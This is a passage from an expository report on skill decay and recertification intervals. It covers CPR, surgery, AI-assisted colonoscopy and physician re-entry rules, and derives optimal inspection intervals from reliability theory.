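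Two other recent studies favoured spaced training but add little evidence. One tested 106 Iranian nursing students on knowledge alone, over a month. The other began with 53 students and ended with 31. ILCOR's *Education Implementation and Teams* (2026), an evidence update from the international committee whose reviews underlie most national resuscitation guidelines, found only these two studies up to February 2025 and left ILCOR's advice unchanged.

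### What the 2025 guidelines recommend

The American Heart Association now recommends booster sessions for anyone who learns resuscitation in a single block. This is its strongest class of recommendation, based on evidence it rates as moderate. It also considers it reasonable to use spaced training instead of a single block. The trials it cites used boosters at intervals from a week to nine months, but the association does not recommend one interval over another. It lists the best training frequency for different groups as a question for future research.

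Nabecker, de Raad and colleagues (2025) say in *European Resuscitation Council Guidelines 2025 Education for Resuscitation* that the best schedule is uncertain, but that repeating the training at least once a year "seems reasonable". ILCOR only suggests that courses may use spaced learning, a weak recommendation based on very low-certainty evidence.

Expert bodies differ on whether much the same trials are moderate or very weak evidence. The American Heart Association explains that the usual grading system suits educational research badly because trainees know which training they are getting, so its experts also considered how important the underlying educational ideas were. That is defensible for deciding whether boosters help, on which most of the trials agree. It would be a poor basis for choosing between three months and six, and the guideline does not recommend one over the other.

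### Why the card still lasts two years

The American guideline describes retraining every one to two years as the traditional approach and does not explain where that interval came from. The trials give good reason to think two years is too long to go without practice, but they do not show what interval should replace it. By Anderson's strict standard, even a month is too long for many nurses, while six months may be acceptable by looser measures.

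Frequent sessions are also hard to sustain. *What can be learned from the literature about intervals and strategies*, a review of retraining in children's CPR, links them to high dropout rates and higher costs. Organizing the sessions may be a greater burden than the hours they take. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 nurses. If each takes a two-hour course every two years to stay certified, training takes an average of 1,000 hours a year. Ten-minute sessions every quarter would take only about 670 hours a year, but the hospital would have to arrange and record 4,000 individual sessions. If nurses lost their authority to work when they missed a session, the hospital would also have to find cover at short notice.

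Making CPR cards expire sooner could also harm patients. A pilot who is out of practice can fly without passengers, but a person in cardiac arrest cannot wait for a better rescuer. According to the American Heart Association, prompt CPR from a bystander doubles the chance of survival, yet fewer than 40 percent of people in cardiac arrest get it. In one study, bystanders with earlier training were three times as likely to attempt CPR as those without it. Telling trained people after three months that their training no longer counts could discourage them from trying, even though imperfect compressions would still be useful.

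Recertification also brings ambulance workers up to date with the science, as Corry and McKenna note in *PCRF Research Alert*. The European council revises the medical content of its courses every five years, according to *Insights from a multinational survey on ERC courses*, so a two-year cycle is short enough to pass on the changes. But the card is a weak guarantee of what its holder knows or can do today. *Hospital nurses' knowledge of adult cardiopulmonary resuscitation*, a review of hospital studies, found that some groups of nurses with high rates of past training still had inadequate knowledge.

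It makes sense to decide how often staff practise separately from how often they renew the card, as some hospitals already do. In the Resuscitation Quality Improvement program, staff practise briefly at their workplace every quarter, on a manikin that gives immediate feedback. The American Heart Association claims in a promotional flyer that training every couple of years "inevitably leads to unacceptable skill decay" and that the program ensures retention. The first claim is remarkable because the association's own courses lead to the card. The second goes too far, since only about a quarter of the Canadian nurses who practised quarterly met the standard. Quarterly practice is probably a good compromise between results and attendance, but it doesn't guarantee that a particular nurse will meet the standard.

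### Whether better scores save patients

All these trials depend on the assumption that people who do better on a manikin will save more lives. This is plausible, because deeper compressions and faster shocks are associated with better survival. But Yeung and colleagues searched the literature up to December 2019 and found no study that compared spaced and single-block training by CPR quality in real arrests or by survival with good brain function.

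Panchal and colleagues (2020) found that after short, frequent practice, hospital staff spent more of each real cardiac arrest pressing on the chest (a higher compression fraction). This suggests that the benefit carries over from manikins to patients, but it does not show that more patients survived.

The most hopeful mortality figures come from a study of newborns by Mduma and colleagues, which Yeung and colleagues also describe. Staff practised newborn resuscitation at work for three to five minutes a week, and deaths in the first 24 hours fell from 11.1 to 7.2 per 1,000 births. The American Heart Association's guideline says that the sessions reduced infant mortality, but the study can't show this because it compared one period with another, and anything else that changed in between could have contributed. The reported figures imply about 20 fewer deaths, but staff stimulated only 73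 more babies than before to get them breathing. That increase seems too small to explain the whole drop. Better technique may also have helped, but its effect would have to be large for the training to explain the rest.

Nabecker and colleagues cite a study that linked resuscitation training on the wards to better survival among children whose hearts stopped in hospital. The study was not randomized either, and hospitals that run such training may be better in other ways.

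Research on advanced courses covers more patients, but it compares teams with and without a trained member rather than recent training with old. Seven observational studies, with a total of 1,507 adults, found better survival to hospital discharge or 30 days when at least one team member had taken an accredited course. Two of the studies, with 455 patients, followed survival to one year and found no clear difference. Most of this work dates from before 2010. ILCOR nevertheless strongly recommends the courses. Greif, Cheng and colleagues (2025) explain in *2025 International Consensus on Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation and Emergency Cardiovascular Care Science* that the committee gave great weight to an uncertain but possibly life-saving benefit from courses that do little harm.

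Studies of ambulance crews provide the only direct evidence on the effect of recent experience. The larger of two studies in the American Heart Association's guideline found that patients survived more often when the crew had treated more cardiac arrests in the past three years. Patients survived less often when the crew had treated none in the past six months than when it had treated one within the past month. The crew's years of service made no difference. Haslbeck and Hoermann found much the same pattern among airline pilots.

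The smaller study found no link with survival to discharge, though it did not adjust for differences between patients. Busy crews may work in cities, where they reach patients sooner, and statistical adjustment may not fully remove that advantage. Treating a real cardiac arrest involves much more than a few minutes on a manikin, so the result does not show that quarterly practice would help a crew that rarely treats one.

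Based on this research, ILCOR suggests that ambulance services track how often their staff treat cardiac arrests and try to ensure that each team includes someone who has treated one recently. This kind of recency rule would not stop anyone from working, because a paramedic who had not treated a cardiac arrest in a year could be paired with a colleague who had treated one last month.

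## Surgical and other procedural skills after a break

Few practising surgeons go a year without operating, whereas some paramedics go that long without treating a cardiac arrest. Research on how surgical skill fades over months therefore mostly follows trainees, who learn a task on a simulator and return later to repeat it. The task is usually from laparoscopic (keyhole) surgery, in which the surgeon works through small cuts with long instruments while watching a screen. A box with a camera imitates this well enough for researchers to record a trainee's speed, movements and force.

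### Trainees on the simulator

In *Objective measurement of retention of laparoscopic skills*, Rahimi, Hardon and colleagues (2023) tested 29 first-year surgical residents from 12 Dutch hospitals before a basic course, right after it and four months later. At four months, the residents were still faster and used less movement and force than before the course. But on one of the two exercises, they were slower and used more force than right after the course.

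The results diverge after longer gaps. *Skills fade*, a review for the General Medical Council, which regulates British doctors, describes a study by Maagaard and colleagues in which beginners had kept their skill after six months without practice but were back at their starting level after 18. *Retention of laparoscopic psychomotor skills after a structured training program* summarizes a study by Hiemstra and colleagues, who retested seven beginners a year after a seven-session course. Some of their skills had declined, but all were still better than before training. The two studies used different gaps and tasks, and results from groups this small can easily differ.

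The reviews usually record whether skill dropped, but not what share of the training gain remained. The microsurgery study from the first section did report that share.

Some skill is lost soon after training. In a study by Stefanidis and colleagues, listed in *Surgery and technical skill decay*, the performance of 14 surgical residents new to simulators declined within about two weeks, then held steady until a retest at around seven months. The same team trained 18 medical students in keyhole suturing until they reached a set score twice in a row. Six months later, the students had retained the skill well, and those who had continued training had retained it better than those who had not.

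Continued training also explains one of the most encouraging results in the General Medical Council's review. Mashaud and colleagues tested 91 surgical residents every six months for up to two years and found high pass rates throughout. According to *Evidence to support the early introduction of laparoscopic suturing skills*, the residents were in an ongoing training programme. The study is good evidence that practice maintains skills, but it can't show how long they last without it.

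Skill loss also depends on the kind of procedure, though two studies of the same procedure can disagree. Sinha and colleagues found that the finest hand movements in keyhole surgery faded fastest. For cricothyroidotomy, an emergency cut through the front of the neck to let a patient breathe, Boet and colleagues found no significant loss among 34 anaesthetists after six months or a year. Stromski and colleagues tested 17 emergency medicine residents two months after training and again up to 18 months after training, and found a clear decline. According to the General Medical Council's review, many such studies do not report whether the doctors practised in between.

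Jackson and colleagues found that surgical residents lost no skill at a simulated knee operation after six months without practising it. But residents usually keep working in a hospital between tests, and that work may have maintained their manual skills, whereas a doctor on leave would not have had that practice.

### Days away from the operating room

Even surgeons who operate all year have short breaks. In *The Nature of Surgeon Human Capital Depreciation*, Hockenberry and Helmchen (2014) asked whether patients are more likely to die when their surgeon has not operated for a few days. They used hospital records of 56,315 coronary bypass operations by 188 surgeons in Pennsylvania between 2006 and 2010. In this operation, the surgeon uses a piece of blood vessel from elsewhere in the body to carry blood around a blocked heart artery.

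Their model of each patient's risk can be written as follows:

risk of death = surgeon's baseline + hospital's baseline + effect of the year + effects of the patient's age, illnesses and other characteristics + effects of recent surgical volume + β × days since the surgeon last operated

The number β is the added risk for each extra day of a gap. Each surgeon has a separate baseline, so the estimate comes from comparing a surgeon's patients after longer gaps with the same surgeon's patients after shorter ones. A surgeon who always has poor results therefore does not raise β.

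Hockenberry and Helmchen ran the model twice, once counting days since the surgeon's last bypass and once counting days since the surgeon's last inpatient procedure of any kind. The table shows, in percentage points, how much each extra day added to the patient's risk of dying in hospital. Busy surgeons are those who performed at least 100 bypasses a year.

| Patients | Number | Died in hospital | Added risk per day since any procedure | Added risk per day since last bypass |
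|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 56,315 | 2.72% | 0.067 | 0.032 |
| Emergencies | 16,702 | 3.95% | 0.202 | 0.038 |
| All patients of busy surgeons | 33,106 | 2.47% | 0.168 | 0.083 |
| Emergencies of busy surgeons | 9,853 | 3.48% | 0.398 | 0.209 |

Only one of the eight estimates, the one for all emergency patients by days since the surgeon's last bypass, could easily be due to chance. An extra day since the surgeon's last procedure of any kind meant about one more death for every 1,500 patients in the whole sample, and one for every 250 emergency patients of busy surgeons.

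Patient selection could distort these figures. A surgeon back from a break might start with the healthiest patients, which would hide some of the harm, or with the most urgent, which would exaggerate it. Hockenberry and Helmchen found no sign that patients had more illnesses, or were more likely to have come in with a heart attack, when their surgeon had been away longer. They also found a larger effect in emergencies, where a call schedule largely decides who operates. Some selection may remain, because hospital billing records leave out much of what a surgeon sees at the bedside, but it is unlikely to explain the whole effect.

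Weekends are harder to rule out as an explanation. On average the surgeons had last performed a procedure two days earlier, and many gaps of two or three days must have included a Saturday and Sunday. If hospitals have fewer staff at weekends, or work more slowly on Mondays, patients could do worse for reasons unrelated to the surgeon's skill. Hockenberry and Helmchen could not adjust for the day of the week because the agency that supplied the records had removed it to protect patients' privacy. They rely instead on an earlier study of bypass surgery in Taiwan, in which weekends did not explain the effect of a break, but hospitals in Pennsylvania may work differently.

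We also can't learn much about a break of several months from such short gaps. At 0.398 percentage points a day, a 90-day break would add 36 points to a risk of about 3.5 percent, which is not credible. The rise must flatten, and the Taiwanese figures suggest it does so early. Compared with patients whose surgeon had done a bypass within the previous two days, mortality was 11 to 14 percent higher after a break of 3 to 14 days and 22 percent higher after a longer one.

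Hospital costs, by contrast, fell by about 0.6 percent, or $210, per patient stay for each extra day since the surgeon's last procedure of any kind. Hockenberry and Helmchen reason that surgeons who had become slower or clumsier would have used more operating time and treatment. They suggest that surgeons returning from a break are more likely to miss a dangerous complication, and that missing one costs less than treating it. This would resemble the trouble that the 747 pilots had with diagnosis and navigation. But a lower bill is very indirect evidence of what a surgeon noticed, and the records contain no measure of attention or dexterity.

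### Summer closures and the pandemic

Some hospitals stop performing weight-loss surgery for part of the summer. *The influence of summer closure on serious postoperative complications in bariatric surgery* found that patients who had a keyhole gastric bypass in the first month after reopening had a higher risk of serious complications, even after adjustment for other known risks. Their operations were also shorter. Many studies treat a shorter operation as a sign of skill, so a study that measured only time might have concluded that surgeons performed better after the break.

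A closure interrupts the work of nurses and anaesthetists as well as surgeons, so the extra complications can't all be attributed to the surgeons' loss of skill. The same is true of the COVID-19 pandemic, when hospitals postponed much of their planned surgery.

Cataract surgery is useful for studying that pause because surgeons perform it often and record a well-defined complication, a tear in the thin capsule behind the lens. In *Impact of cessation of regular cataract surgery during the COVID pandemic*, Theodoraki, Naderi and colleagues (2022) counted these tears at one London hospital.

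| Period | Operations | Capsule tears |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to mid-January 2020 | 2,276 | 1.67% |
| June 2020 to mid-January 2021, after the first lockdown | 999 | 1.30% |
| Late January to July 2021, during and after the second lockdown | 846 | 3.55% |

The tear rate did not rise after the first lockdown but more than doubled after the second, an increase too large to attribute to chance. Skill decay does not explain this well, because only two weeks separated the second period from the third. The hospital also did about the same number of operations a month in both, roughly 137, compared with 200 before the pandemic. The effects of reduced practice may have built up over a year, or less experienced surgeons may have done more of the operations in 2021. The third period had only about 30 tears, so a few surgeons could account for much of the increase.

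*Complications during elective cataract surgery* found a lower complication rate after a two-month pause than before it. The researchers warn that patients in 2019 seem to have had more risk factors than those in 2020. If surgeons restarted with easier cases, which would be a sensible policy, the lower rate could hide some loss of skill.

Surgeons themselves were more pessimistic. *Surgical Skill Decay as a Result of the COVID-19 Pandemic* describes the earlier research as mostly questionnaires, in which nearly 70 percent of respondents felt that their skills and confidence had suffered. Doctors are poor judges of their own competence, according to the General Medical Council's review, and confidence may fall faster than skill. Together, the studies of closures and pauses make a small, temporary rise in complications plausible after some breaks, but they don't support any particular number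 of weeks as a threshold.

### Colonoscopy with and without AI

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the large bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Software can now analyze the video live and draw a box around anything suspicious. Doctors who use it still do colonoscopies every week, as airline pilots still fly with the autopilot on, but they get less practice at searching without help.

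Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, compared colonoscopies done without AI at four centres in Poland in the three months before the AI software was introduced and the three months after. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, the 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients before (28.4 percent) and 145 of 648 after (22.4 percent). The drop of 6 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after adjustment for other differences.

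A fall of a fifth in three months is alarming if the software caused it. But nobody assigned doctors or patients at random, and the two periods could have differed in season, patient mix or some other trend. Once AI was available, the patients examined without it may also have differed from earlier patients. The review calls the result an early signal, which seems right.

The first substantial reply came from Norway in June. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies at three clinics. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. Doctors counted as inexperienced if they had done between 100 and 1,000 colonoscopies before the trial, and as experienced if they had done more than 1,000. The table shows the share of colonoscopies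 in which they found at least one polyp of five millimetres or more. Polyps are growths of any kind, including adenomas.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they were using it. Neither group did significantly better or worse afterwards than at the start. Among the experienced doctors, three improved and three got worse, as one would expect from chance alone.

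The trial weakens the case for lasting harm but doesn't contradict the Polish result. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error includes a fall from 28 to about 23 percent. These doctors also found no more polyps with AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it much. Three of the seven inexperienced doctors did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase, too few to reveal a modest change.

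The timing also differs, since Budzyń and colleagues tested unassisted work while the doctors were still using AI with other patients, and Pedersen and colleagues tested it after the software had gone. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any deskilling may wear off. The average could also have hidden a loss if the doctors relearned quickly over their first few patients.

Pedersen and colleagues mention a possible mechanism. In an experiment by Troya and colleagues, doctors' eyes travelled less across the screen when the detection software was on. A doctor used to waiting for the software's box may also search less widely when the software is off. That would be a change of habit rather than a forgotten skill, and a reminder might be enough to correct it, but any adenomas missed in the meantime would be just as harmful to patients.

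Two other studies are more encouraging. Okumura and colleagues, whom Pedersen and colleagues also discuss, found that detection without AI did not decline in the three years after the software arrived, though doctors may have improved for other reasons in that time. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that trainees who had learned with AI scored better on quality measures in later colonoscopies than those who had learned without it, but the study compared only six doctors. *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening*, another 2026 review, still lists loss of skill among the open controversies.

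A hospital could not tell from a count of recent colonoscopies whether a doctor can still do them well without AI. A doctor who did 200 last year, all with AI, has had no recent practice working alone. A hospital that wants its doctors to cope when the software fails would have to record unassisted procedures separately, or schedule some.

### What returning doctors have to do

American doctors who stop seeing patients for a few years can usually keep their licences. The Federation of State Medical Boards' *Reentry to Practice* (2025), guidance for state licensing bodies, recommends allowing this if they pay the fees and meet requirements such as continuing education. After two or more years away, they should normally go through a re-entry process before treating patients again.

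The two-year mark prompts the board to review the individual case, but unlike the pilots' 90-day limit, it does not automatically end any authority. The board may consider how long the doctor practised before leaving, whether they taught or reviewed charts while away, and whether they intend to perform procedures. The board and the doctor then agree on a plan, which can include tests, courses and supervised work.

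Under this guidance, a supervisor observes the returning doctor for a set period and reports to the board. Ideally the supervisor holds specialist certification and has practised in the same field for the past five years without disciplinary trouble. A mentor gives advice but has no special duty to report, so only the supervisor produces evidence the board can act on.

In states that offer no training licence for returning doctors, those whose licences have lapsed may have no lawful way to get the supervised practice that the board requires. Doctors often need a licence to get liability insurance, and need both to get permission to work in a hospital. The passenger rule for pilots avoids this problem by letting them fly alone. Supervised return programmes are also expensive, and the doctor usually pays.

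Some states have stricter rules than others. The Washington Medical Commission's *Reentry to Practice*, adopted in November 2025, only encourages doctors to complete a programme after 24 months away and suggests an informal one after 12. North Carolina used to let doctors who had been away for two years design their own programmes, subject to approval. The North Carolina Medical Board found it hard to judge these applicants' competence and now sends them to an outside organization for assessment (*Board changes reentry requirements*, 2014).

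In Britain, the threshold is much shorter and the check much lighter. Under the Academy of Medical Royal Colleges' *Return to Practice Guidance*, doctors have a professional duty to be up to date and safe, and employers should arrange suitable support. Its checklists are for doctors who have been away for three months or more. The table also includes the British registration rules, as the General Medical Council's review described them about a decade ago.

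| Body | Time away | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Federation of State Medical Boards | 2 years or more | Re-entry process, decided case by case |
| Academy of Medical Royal Colleges | 3 months or more | Checklist of learning and support needs |
| General Medical Council | 2 to 5 years | Depends on the doctor's circumstances |
| General Medical Council | More than 5 years | Work only in an approved setting |
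| Health and Care Professions Council, for several other UK health professions | More than 2 years | 30 days of updating |
| Health and Care Professions Council | More than 5 years | 60 days of updating |

At the time of that review, Finland, France and Ireland required no proof of fitness from doctors returning after a break.

### The evidence behind two years and three months

The federation bases its two-year threshold on the experience of state boards and of experts in assessing doctors. The three-month figure in the British guidance came from the consensus of a working group, which promised to revise it if better research appeared. Both bodies are open about how they chose their figures, and neither could have done much better with the research available.

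The General Medical Council's review concludes that skills decline over 6 to 18 months, steeply at first and then more slowly. It found no agreement on when a returning doctor needs an assessment. Studies tend to stop at two years, and the review warns against attaching meaning to that cutoff because researchers rarely have the time or money to continue. As in other research on skill decay, most of the evidence comes from people who had recently learned a single skill.

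Only one study in the review measured the abilities of doctors returning after a real absence. Grace and colleagues (2011) assessed 62 American doctors who had stopped work for reasons other than discipline, using long interviews with specialists, exercises with simulated patients, and written and cognitive tests. About a quarter needed little further education, most of the rest needed a moderate or considerable amount, and four needed something like a new residency. Older doctors and those who had been away longer did worse.

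The British academy relied on this study, and Washington cites it too. The study gives good reason to assess doctors before they return, since so many needed help. It is weaker evidence of decay, because the doctors had not taken the same tests before they left, and some may have had gaps in their knowledge all along. A trend over years also doesn't show that anything changes at two years or at three months.

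There is no evidence on how patients fare when doctors return to practice after a period of inactivity. In 2009 Freed and colleagues interviewed representatives of all 64 American licensing boards and reported that no research had examined the question. In the federation's recent survey, 69 percent of the boards that answered kept no figures on how many people had left practice and applied to return. The federation now urges boards to track who completes re-entry and who later receives complaints.

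Regulators can also cause a break in practice by suspending a doctor for misconduct or illness. The suspension order may set conditions for returning to work without mentioning lost skills. The federation advises boards to warn in such orders that a long absence may bring its own re-entry requirements. This rightly keeps the reason for the suspension separate from the loss of practice.

### A gap in one procedure or in all practice

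The federation counts direct, consultative and supervisory patient care as active practice. A surgeon who sees patients in a clinic for three years without operating therefore does not count as absent from practice. A board may consider whether a doctor intends to perform procedures, but only once an absence has brought the doctor to its attention.

Hockenberry and Helmchen's results offer some support for counting all practice together. In every group of patients, an extra day since the surgeon's last procedure of any kind added more risk than an extra day since the last bypass. They conclude that surgeons can keep up their skill at bypass surgery by doing other operations in between, such as replacing heart valves. This is plausible for operations that use many of the same skills, over gaps of a few days. The results are not evidence that surgeons keep their skill when they have only seen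 patients in a clinic, or that they keep their skill at a rare operation they last performed two years ago.

Related work also seems to help doctors keep their emergency skills. In a study described in the General Medical Council's review, Ali and colleagues tested doctors two to eight years after a course on treating severe injuries. Those who saw more than 50 injured patients a year did better at every interval, though each group had only 12 doctors.

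Some medical specialties focus more on procedures than the licensing rules do. According to the British Geriatrics Society's *Out of Programme Time*, British trainees normally have a review after more than 12 months away from their programme, but those in highly technical fields such as anaesthetics face stricter reassessment and sometimes extra training.

The American military has gone further and measures surgeons' readiness for combat by the operations they perform. Schoenfeld, Ho and colleagues (2023), in *Changes in Surgical Volume in Military Medical Treatment Facilities*, found that this measure fell by 36 percent during the pandemic. It fell by 50 percent for removing part of the bowel and by 61 percent for repairing an aneurysm, a dangerous bulge in an artery. These figures measure practice rather than skill, so they do not mean that surgeons became 36 percent worse, but they do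 show which operations working surgeons were getting less practice in. A state board would need similar records to notice such a gap, and 43 percent of the boards that answered the federation's survey do not even ask whether a doctor is seeing patients.

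## The reasons for a time limit and how long it should be

Regulators did not base the pilots' 90 days or the returning doctors' two years on measurements of skill decay. Such limits may still be sensible, because forgetting is only one of seven reasons for letting authority run out. Each reason depends on different facts, and for some of them it is better to end authority after an event, such as the arrival of new equipment, or to require a number of recent uses, such as the pilot's three landings, than to set an expiry date.

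| Reason | When it does not hold | What suits it |
|---|---|---|
| Skill lost through disuse | The skill lasts, or the holder keeps using it | Count of recent uses |
| Loss the holder does not notice | Holders can tell that they have slipped, and act on it | Clock, with a check by someone else |
| Change in the holder, such as illness | Such changes are harmless or always come to light | Event trigger if sudden, clock if gradual |
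| Change in methods and tools | People still do the work in the same way | Event trigger |
| Evidence of ability that grows old | Nothing important could have changed, or newer evidence keeps arriving | Clock, or a record of recent results |
| Burden of proof on the holder | Stopping fit people does more harm than letting unfit people continue | Clock |
| A regular chance to set new conditions | The regulator can change the conditions for existing holders at any time | Clock |

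### What each reason depends on

An expiry date alone does not protect well against skill loss from disuse. A two-year CPR card expires on the same day for a paramedic who treats a cardiac arrest every week and for one who has treated none since the course. Counting how often each has recently used the skill would distinguish them, provided the count covers the right skill. The 747 pilots, for example, flew constantly but still had trouble navigating without the computer.

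Even careful people need a rule telling them when to practise or stop work, because they often don't notice their own decline. The new private pilots in the FAA's 1983 study could hardly tell which tasks they had lost, and *Review of Mandatory Maintenance of Certification in the USA* (Peri and Eisenberg, 2025) cites research showing that doctors are overconfident about their diagnoses. Counting how often someone uses a skill doesn't solve this, because they can make the same mistake a hundred times. Someone else has to check their skills, and the check has to be scheduled in advance because nothing signals when it is needed.

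People who practise regularly can still become ill. A surgeon with a worsening tremor may operate every day, so a long list of recent operations would be falsely reassuring. A heart attack can trigger a check at once, but failing eyesight has no single event to trigger one, so a time limit suits it better, with a shorter interval at ages when the risk is higher.

New methods and tools are usually introduced on a known date. A hospital that buys a different defibrillator should train its staff before they use it, not when their certification cards expire. The same applies when the required depth of chest compressions changes. A fixed renewal period is still useful for teaching many small changes together when none would justify its own course.

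A certificate becomes weaker evidence of ability as it ages, even for a holder whose ability has not changed. Suppose that each year 5 percent of the certificate holders who are still up to standard fall below it, for whatever reason. Of those who passed the test, 77 percent will be up to standard after five years and 60 percent after ten. A doctor whose ability has not changed in ten years holds the same certificate as a colleague who has fallen below the standard, and an employer who sees only the certificates can't tell them apart.

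A pass from ten years ago is weaker evidence of skill than one from yesterday because the holder may have changed since. This is a reason for a time limit even if a particular holder has not changed. More recent evidence can replace a repeat test. A hospital that tracks each surgeon's results, for example, may already know more than it would learn from an examination.

The burden of proof matters most when nobody acts, because authority then lapses if it has a time limit but continues if it can only be revoked. Expiry is the better default when an unfit person would do much more harm than having nobody in the role, and when holders can prove their fitness more easily than the regulator can discover that they are unfit. Bystander CPR doesn't meet the first condition, because a rescuer who is out of practice is much better than none. An event trigger can also put the burden on the holder, but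 only if the holder can't hide the event.

Regulators can sometimes set new conditions without making credentials expire. In 1973, the FAA introduced the flight review for pilots whose certificates never expired. By contrast, when the American Board of Internal Medicine (ABIM), which certifies internists (specialists in adult medicine), stopped issuing lifelong certificates in 1990, it exempted doctors who already had one. Doctors certified later had to renew every ten years, so the board could attach new requirements to renewal.

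One set of rules can combine all three tools, as the 1945 American rules on inspecting and testing airplanes did.

### The best interval between checks

Where a time limit is appropriate, its length depends on how much a check costs and what happens without one. Engineers have studied this problem for standby equipment, such as a hospital's emergency generator, which can fail without anyone noticing until the power goes out. A professional can likewise fall below the required standard without anyone noticing. Barlow, Hunter and Proschan published the classic treatment, *Optimum Checking Procedures*, in 1963. In *Inspection policies* (1988), Kaio and Osaki call the 1963 policy the most famous inspection policy.

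A simple version needs four quantities. Let c be the cost of one check, r the number of failures per holder per year, h the harm done for each year a failure goes unnoticed, and T the number of years between checks. A failure means falling below the required standard.

There are 1/T checks a year, which cost c/T. A failure can begin at any time between two checks, so on average it lasts half an interval, T/2, before the next check finds it. It therefore does hT/2 of harm. With r failures a year, the total is:

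cost per year = c/T + rhT/2

The first part falls as the interval grows, and the second part rises. The total is lowest where its slope is zero:

−c/T² + rh/2 = 0, so T = √(2c/(rh))

Suppose a check costs $2,000 (c), one holder in 20 fails each year (r = 0.05), and an unnoticed failure causes $80,000 of harm a year (h). Then 2c and rh both equal 4,000, so the best interval is one year. The next table shows the yearly cost per holder at other intervals.

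| Interval | Checks | Unnoticed failures | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 8.0 | 0.5 | 8.5 |
| 6 months | 4.0 | 1.0 | 5.0 |
| 1 year | 2.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| 2 years | 1.0 | 4.0 | 5.0 |
| 4 years | 0.5 | 8.0 | 8.5 |

An interval twice as long as the best one, or half as long, raises the total by only a quarter. Because the formula takes a square root, an estimate of harm that is four times too high only halves the interval. Regulators can therefore defend round numbers. The difference between 18 and 24 months is rarely worth arguing over, but the difference between three months and two years is.

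Few regulators know r or h, and the FAA withdrew its annual flight review for lack of similar figures. But the formula can also be used in reverse, to find how much harm would justify an existing interval. Suppose a check costs $400 and one pilot in 20 falls below standard each year. Checking every two years is right if a year of unnoticed failure does about $4,000 of harm on average, while checking every three months is right only if it does $256,000. A regulator that can't estimate the harm exactly may still know which figure is closer.

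How often to check people is a separate question from how long an unchecked person should be allowed to keep working. Suppose no examiner is available, a fit holder does useful work worth 20 a year, and an unfit one does net harm of 80. Stopping the holder is worthwhile only if the chance of unfitness exceeds 20/(20 + 80), or 20 percent. At a failure rate of 5 percent a year, the chance reaches that level a little over four years after the last check. Checks would still be due every year, but missing one because no examiner was free would not justify an immediate ban. However, if missing a check had no consequences, many people would not bother to take it. A reasonable compromise is an easier way back for people who are only a little late, such as American flight instructors have.

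### When the formula's assumptions fail

The formula assumes that failures are rare, that every check finds any failure and puts it right, and that the failure rate is constant. It makes little difference in the example that failures are not infinitely rare. *Inspection Policies*, a chapter of Nakagawa's *Maintenance Theory of Reliability* (2005), gives an exact equation for a constant failure rate, based on the total cost up to the discovery of a failure:

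e^(rT) − (1 + rT) = rc/h

With the numbers above, the exact formula gives 0.99 years, about three days less than the simple one. The difference is larger when failures are common and do little harm. If r were 0.5 and h were 2, the simple formula would give two years and the exact one about 1.7.

Tests that miss failures make more difference. Let m be the chance that a check misses an existing failure. Some failures then last an extra interval, some last two, and so on, which lengthens the average wait from T/2 to T/2 + Tm/(1 − m). The best interval becomes:

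T = √(2c(1 − m)/(rh(1 + m)))

Kaio and Osaki make the same correction in a more general model. In the example, the best interval falls from a year to about ten months if the test misses one failure in five, and to seven months if it misses half.

More frequent checking does not fully make up for a poor test. The lowest possible cost is 6.9 a year with the test that misses half of all failures and 4 with a perfect test. An employer could pay three times as much for each perfect test as for each poor one and be no worse off. Improving a test may therefore be better than repeating it more often.

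The correction also assumes that a second test has a fresh chance of finding what the first one missed. That is often untrue. The pilots' three landings, for example, never test how they handle an engine failure. Course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare include a separate term for faults a test can't detect when calculating the average time a standby system is out of action. If 2 percent of holders in the example had such a fault, it would add 1.6 a year, whatever the interval.

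*Human Error Considerations and Annunciator Effects in Determining Optimal Test Intervals* (McWilliams and Martz, 1981) models human error in the inspection of safety systems at nuclear power plants. It assumes an error rate of about 1 percent and then varies it. Missing a failure during an inspection changed the best interval only slightly. The most important error was leaving a good system in a bad state, for example by forgetting to return a valve to its normal position. Checking people's skills seldom makes those skills worse, though a poor instructor can teach a bad habit.

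They also found that an alarm announcing 99 percent of failures as they occurred made the best interval about four times as long. In a profession, colleagues, complaints and incident reports can serve as an alarm. If colleagues immediately noticed three of every four failures in the example, only 0.0125 hidden failures would arise a year and the best interval would double to two years. Where nobody sees the work, as on a private pilot's solo flights, the regulator has to rely more on the time limit.

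The failure rate rises the longer a skill goes unused, so it can't be treated as constant. Keller's *Optimum Checking Schedules for Systems Subject to Random Failure* (1974) handles this by letting the frequency of checks vary over time. The best interval at any moment is then roughly √(2c/(rh)), where r is the failure rate at that moment. If r rises from 0.05 in the first year away to 0.2 in the second, the interval shrinks from a year to six months.

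*Inspection Policies* includes an example in which the failure rate rises in proportion to age. For equipment that lasts about 443 units of time on average, the first check should come at 206 units, the second 102 units later, and the tenth only 53 units after the ninth. A regulator that tested inactive people without retraining them would need a similar schedule, with shorter gaps between tests as time passed.

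If the check also restores the skill, as the three landings may do, the risk drops back each time and the interval can stay the same. Suppose r is zero just after practice and rises steadily to 0.1 after a year, averaging 0.05 over that year. The yearly cost is then c/T + hkT²/6, where k is the yearly increase in r, here 0.1. This cost is lowest when T is the cube root of 3c/(hk), or about 11 months.

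That is barely shorter than before, but making the interval too long now costs more than making it too short. A two-year interval costs 6.3 a year and a six-month interval costs 4.3, whereas both cost 5 when the rate was constant. If a skill fades with disuse and nobody is sure how fast, it is safer to make the interval too short than too long. Keller also worked out a schedule that minimizes the worst possible cost when the probability of failure is unknown.

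### Whether expiring certificates improve practice

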